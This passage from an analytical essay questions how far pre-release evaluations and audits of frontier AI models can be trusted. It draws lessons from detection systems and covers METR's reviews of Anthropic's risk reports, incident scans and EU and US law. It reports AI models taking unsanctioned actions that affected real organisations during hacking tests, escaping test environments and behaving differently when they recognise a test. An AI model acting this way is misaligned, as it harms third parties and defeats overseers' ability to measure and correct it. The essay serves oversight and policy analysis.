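They apply mainly to reassuring results. If a model misbehaves in a test, the test shows at least that it can, however artificial the conditions were. If it behaves well, the result has many of the weaknesses of a vendor's accuracy figure. The argument from detection systems to frontier AI runs as follows:

1. Published accuracy figures for deployed detection systems have often failed to predict results in the field.
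2. The causes were general ones, not peculiar to the products involved.
3. Evaluations of frontier AI models share those causes.
4. Their results therefore deserve less trust until someone has checked them in use.

### Are the audited systems a fair sample?

Auditors tend to examine products that people already complain about. Suppose 1,000 detection systems are on sale, and 100 of them have badly overstated accuracy claims. If auditors examine half of those 100 but only 2 per cent of the other 900, they will examine 68 systems and find badly overstated claims for 50. Anyone who read only the audits would conclude that 74 per cent of systems have such claims, when the true figure is 10 per cent.

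Selection can also work the other way, because auditors can't examine a system whose owner keeps the records closed, and owners with bad results have the most reason to close them. The audits therefore show that large gaps occur, but not how common they are.

Several systems performed as well in the field as in testing, or better. The second version of Epic's sepsis model did about as well at four health systems as Epic had reported. The hospital infection model lost almost no performance in its first year of live use, and Essex Police's 2026 deployments produced fewer false alerts than the laboratory's rates predicted. The Epic case is the most useful because the first version had performed much worse in the field than the company reported. Epic had since adopted a standard definition of sepsis, which suggests that a test can predict field performance well if it measures what users care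 about.

So the first premise is true only in a weaker form: published figures sometimes fail badly, and a reader can't tell from the figure alone which ones will. That is a good reason to ask for a field check, but it doesn't justify a fixed discount, such as assuming that every developer's score is 30 points too high.

### Which causes carry over?

Some causes are clearly general. The arithmetic of base rates holds for any detector, including the classifiers that screen requests to an AI model, and the choice of measure affected all four kinds of system in the earlier sections. Others are a poor guide to what to expect from a language model, because averaging quarterly wages was a rule at one Michigan agency and nobody has explained the 39-point gap between the two Essex tests.

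Developers of frontier AI choose what to measure and how to report it. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, for example, Anthropic argued that its models pose little danger from misalignment, meaning acting on aims the company did not intend. The company wrote the definitions, divided the case into eight claims and judged each one. It also included a review of the assessment by its own model, Claude. Anthropic rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, and cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

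Conditions also differ between test and use, and a classifier that performs well in tests blocks nothing where it is switched off. In May 2025 Anthropic began deploying models with classifiers meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not cover contractors' conversations for the next eleven months.

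Small samples tend to miss rare failures in frontier AI too. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Behaviour that common is hard to miss, but if it had occurred at a rate of one run in 1,000, there would have been a 96 per cent chance of not seeing it in 43 runs.

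### Where the comparison breaks down

A gunshot detector does one task, so an auditor can list the known shootings and count how many it detected. A general model writes code, drafts contracts and answers medical questions. Nobody has a full list of the ways it could cause harm, so it has no overall sensitivity to measure. A verdict such as "low risk of catastrophe" is even harder to check, because a catastrophe may not happen even if the risk is high.

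Ajeya Cotra (2026), who studies the risk of losing control of AI, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about safety that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. They publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

The direction of the error also differs. A vendor's figure usually describes something buyers want, so careless or selective testing tends to make the product look better than it is. Careless testing for a dangerous ability tends to make an AI model look weaker, and therefore safer, than it is.

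| Test of a frontier model | Usual error of a poor test | How it could err the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Useful work | Overstates ability, if training included similar tasks | Testers give the model poor tools or too little time |
| Dangerous ability | Understates ability, if testers don't try hard enough | Written exams exaggerate what a beginner could do in a laboratory |
| Behaviour | Understates misconduct, if the tests leave out the situation that triggers it | A contrived scenario provokes acts that ordinary work would not |
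| Safeguards | Overstates protection, if attackers use methods the testers missed | Hired attackers are more skilled than most real ones |

Trusting an evaluation less can therefore mean expecting the model to be either less or more capable than reported. A reader who distrusts a coding benchmark should probably expect less capability, while one who distrusts a finding that the model can't help with a cyberattack should expect more.

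Unlike a microphone, a model may also respond to being tested. In 43 per cent of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's reviewers judged that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little idea whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

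Results also go out of date faster. New York's auditors could study alerts from 2022 and 2023 and still tell the city something about the system it was paying for. But a frontier AI developer can change the model, its tools or the software around it at any time. An audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026).

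The most serious difference is that checking a frontier model in use might reveal a failure only after it had caused irreversible harm. Michigan's agency refunded people it had wrongly accused, but the deaths from an engineered epidemic couldn't be undone. A record without catastrophes wouldn't prove that a model is safe enough, either. If a model has completed 100 million independent tasks without a catastrophe, the rule of three still allows a rate of up to three in 100 million. At a billion tasks a year, that could mean 30 catastrophes annually. Nobody believes the real figure for today's models is anywhere near that high, but that confidence comes from reasons to think the models couldn't or wouldn't cause a catastrophe, and those reasons have to be checked in some way other than counting failures in use.

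### What tests before release can still settle

Defenders of pre-release testing can reasonably reply that one of its purposes is to rule out clear dangers, which doesn't require predicting rates in use. If expert testers switch off a model's safeguards, give it good tools and still can't get it through the easy steps of an attack, a criminal with the same model is unlikely to manage the hard ones. This argument doesn't require a base rate, but it does depend on testers trying hard, and it gets weaker as models improve. Once models were beating virologists on written tests, those tests could no longer rule out much, and a laboratory trial with nine successes was too small to replace them.

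Tests can also find problems, and they don't need a representative sample to do so. Nine bad runs in 43 were enough to show that something was wrong with the model, the setup or both. The testers had turned off the usual safeguards, so that fraction doesn't measure how often customers will see such behaviour.

The other main use is comparing models. If two models take the same test, many of its faults affect both and partly cancel out. The automated judge of freelance projects scored newer models far too leniently, but it still ranked them almost correctly. Faults don't always cancel out, though. Epoch AI's benchmark index rated two models roughly equal when their performance on Epoch's own work was far apart. Faults also wouldn't cancel out in a behaviour test if one model recognised the test more often than the other and behaved better as a result.

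The fourth step of the argument should therefore be narrower. A percentage from a pre-release test is a poor forecast of the rate in use until someone has compared the two. A failure found in a test deserves immediate attention, and a ranking deserves moderate trust. When a harm is too severe to wait for evidence from use, outsiders must instead check the reasoning and evidence behind the claim, as METR has tried to do at Anthropic.

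### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In March METR (2026) examined the company's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage its work. The main dispute was whether Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough to find a problem. METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not already been in public use. In May METR (2026) reviewed the risk that AI would automate research and development in a dangerous way. It agreed that the risk was very low, but it found the report's own evidence inadequate and relied also on evidence from after the model's release.

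Both reviews support checking results in use. That is a problem for anyone who hopes to settle the question before deployment, because evidence from use would come too late if a model really was dangerous.

The October review dealt with misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any passage, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing the company's comments.

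Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

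The reason for their agreement matters more than the agreement. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model has a 1 per cent chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, a 20 per cent chance of trying if it can, and a 50 per cent chance of getting past the safeguards if it tries. The overall risk is 0.1 per cent:

0.01 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.001

If a more capable successor has a 50 per cent chance of being able to cause harm, the risk rises to 5 per cent, even if its alignment and safeguards are unchanged. A "low" risk rating that depends on a model's limited ability therefore can't be carried over to the next model.

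The reviewers also could not rule out that Anthropic had left something out of its internal report, by mistake or on purpose. They were checking an argument and did not have the access to go through logs or question staff. Anthropic lists some things the argument might be missing: stronger hidden abilities than it believes, sudden changes as models grow, more awareness of being tested, and misalignment that appears only in particular situations.

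Their review had no equivalent of a seeded trial either. To test whether this kind of review catches dangerous models, someone would have to give the reviewers reports on models with planted faults and count how many of the faults they found.

METR had much more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which was published on 5 November and drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A purely ceremonial audit would not have produced such a specific disagreement with the company.

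Readers can check that disagreement less easily than the October findings, whose reviewers had seen little evidence but could publish all of it. METR discloses in the companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, and it lists the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a different reviewer might have read it differently.

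Both of METR's reviews came late, 97 and 113 days after 15 July, the end of the period Anthropic's report covered. A week after the second review, cheema was already writing about Mythos 5.2, a later model than any in the report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also comments on the delay, and notes that the trust that helps oversee Anthropic could have requested an outside review but had not done so.

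### What each remedy would detect

Staged release means giving a model to a small group before everyone else, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 for 13 days. It can reveal faults that are fairly common in ordinary work. If the first users complete 100,000 varied tasks without a serious incident, the rate is probably below about 1 in 33,000. But selected partners are unlikely to include criminals, so the absence of incidents during this period is weak evidence about misuse. Staged release also can't detect harm done inside the company before the release. Axios reports that Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, which seems to be stronger than Mythos, so a rule that applied only at release might never apply to it.

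Incident reporting depends on developers noticing an incident and recognising it as one, which can take a long time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup gave them access. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, when staff assembling transcripts for METR noticed a set that the search had missed.

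The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. That is good evidence that such incidents were not common, but weak evidence that there were only four, because a scan that missed half of all incidents would still find all four known ones about one time in 16. Three of the four had also turned up in an earlier automated search, so they may be easier to find than most.

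Outsiders with access can find a weak argument, a favourable choice of evidence or, as with the missed transcripts, a gap that nobody inside had noticed. In a pilot for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, where no customer could have seen them misbehave. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. The company says that evaluators should hold no equity in the firm they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. However, evaluators still depend on the company if it can withdraw their access.

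An audit of live use would have been the best way to find the missing bioweapon filters. Auditors could have sent harmless dummy requests, which the classifiers should recognise and block, through every route people use to reach the model. If working classifiers block 95.6 per cent of such requests, as in Anthropic's published test, the chance of three in a row getting through is about 1 in 12,000. Three unblocked requests through the contractors' route would therefore have been almost conclusive evidence of a fault, and could have revealed it eleven months earlier. Finding safeguards that don't work at all takes little work with this kind of audit. Measuring how many clever attacks get through takes much more, and auditors would learn little about abilities that no user has tried to exploit.

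### Current proposals for frontier AI auditing

The most detailed proposal, from Brundage and colleagues, is for auditors to use confidential information to examine the whole company, including its security, its decision-making and the models it uses only internally. The proposal describes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

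The proposal recommends the lowest level, which is the best of current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI, and the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It acknowledges that the top two levels are not yet feasible, so for now an auditor still has to assume that the company isn't hiding anything important.

Brundage and colleagues suggest keeping audits current by combining deep periodic assessments with automated monitoring and extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when those assumptions no longer held. Under that rule, METR's October verdict would have lapsed as soon as Anthropic had a substantially more capable model. They also propose accrediting auditors, setting up a body to audit the auditors, and making audits a condition of some government contracts.

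Some of the paper's many contributors work for METR and Apollo Research, which already assess models and could gain work and influence from such a scheme. This is a good reason to support the paper's call for public checks on audit quality, though not to dismiss the proposal.

Cotra thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control. She wants companies to publish the evidence about risk so that researchers can develop standards from it. Her objection is strong against certifying a model as safe but weaker against narrower audits, since nobody needs a science of misalignment to check whether a filter is running or whether a company searched all its transcripts. According to Anthropic, companies signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have pledged to work with independent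 auditors or evaluators. How much those auditors can check will depend on the access they get.

### Legal powers in Europe and the United States

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. The Commission therefore doesn't have to rely on pledges, and it could use these powers to uncover what a company declines to show a voluntary evaluator. But if it tests a model, its results will have the same weaknesses as anyone else's.

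The law's reach is also uncertain. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, after both disclosed that agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts such testing outside the act, The Next Web reported in October. If they are right, the Commission could inspect a model on sale in Europe but might have no power over a break-in by the same model during a test.

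California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour deadline. Neither deadline helps if the company takes seven months to notice the incident. California's definition of a critical incident also mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has come about, so the four break-ins by Claude models may not have qualified.

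SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which could cover a model like Model 2. It doesn't require independent audits, so the state would rely on the developer's own account, much as New York relied on SoundThinking's alerts to score the company's performance.

Federal law could replace some of these rules. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked bill that Anthropic drafted for Congress, which would override significant parts of state law. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, says the bill would also set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a dangerous system. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company had played a key role in passing SB 53 and had argued for a stronger version of it. Mowshowitz found the draft stronger in some ways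 and weaker in others than the Frontier Act, a rival federal proposal. Because the draft would displace so much state law, Mowshowitz did not find it clearly better than passing nothing.
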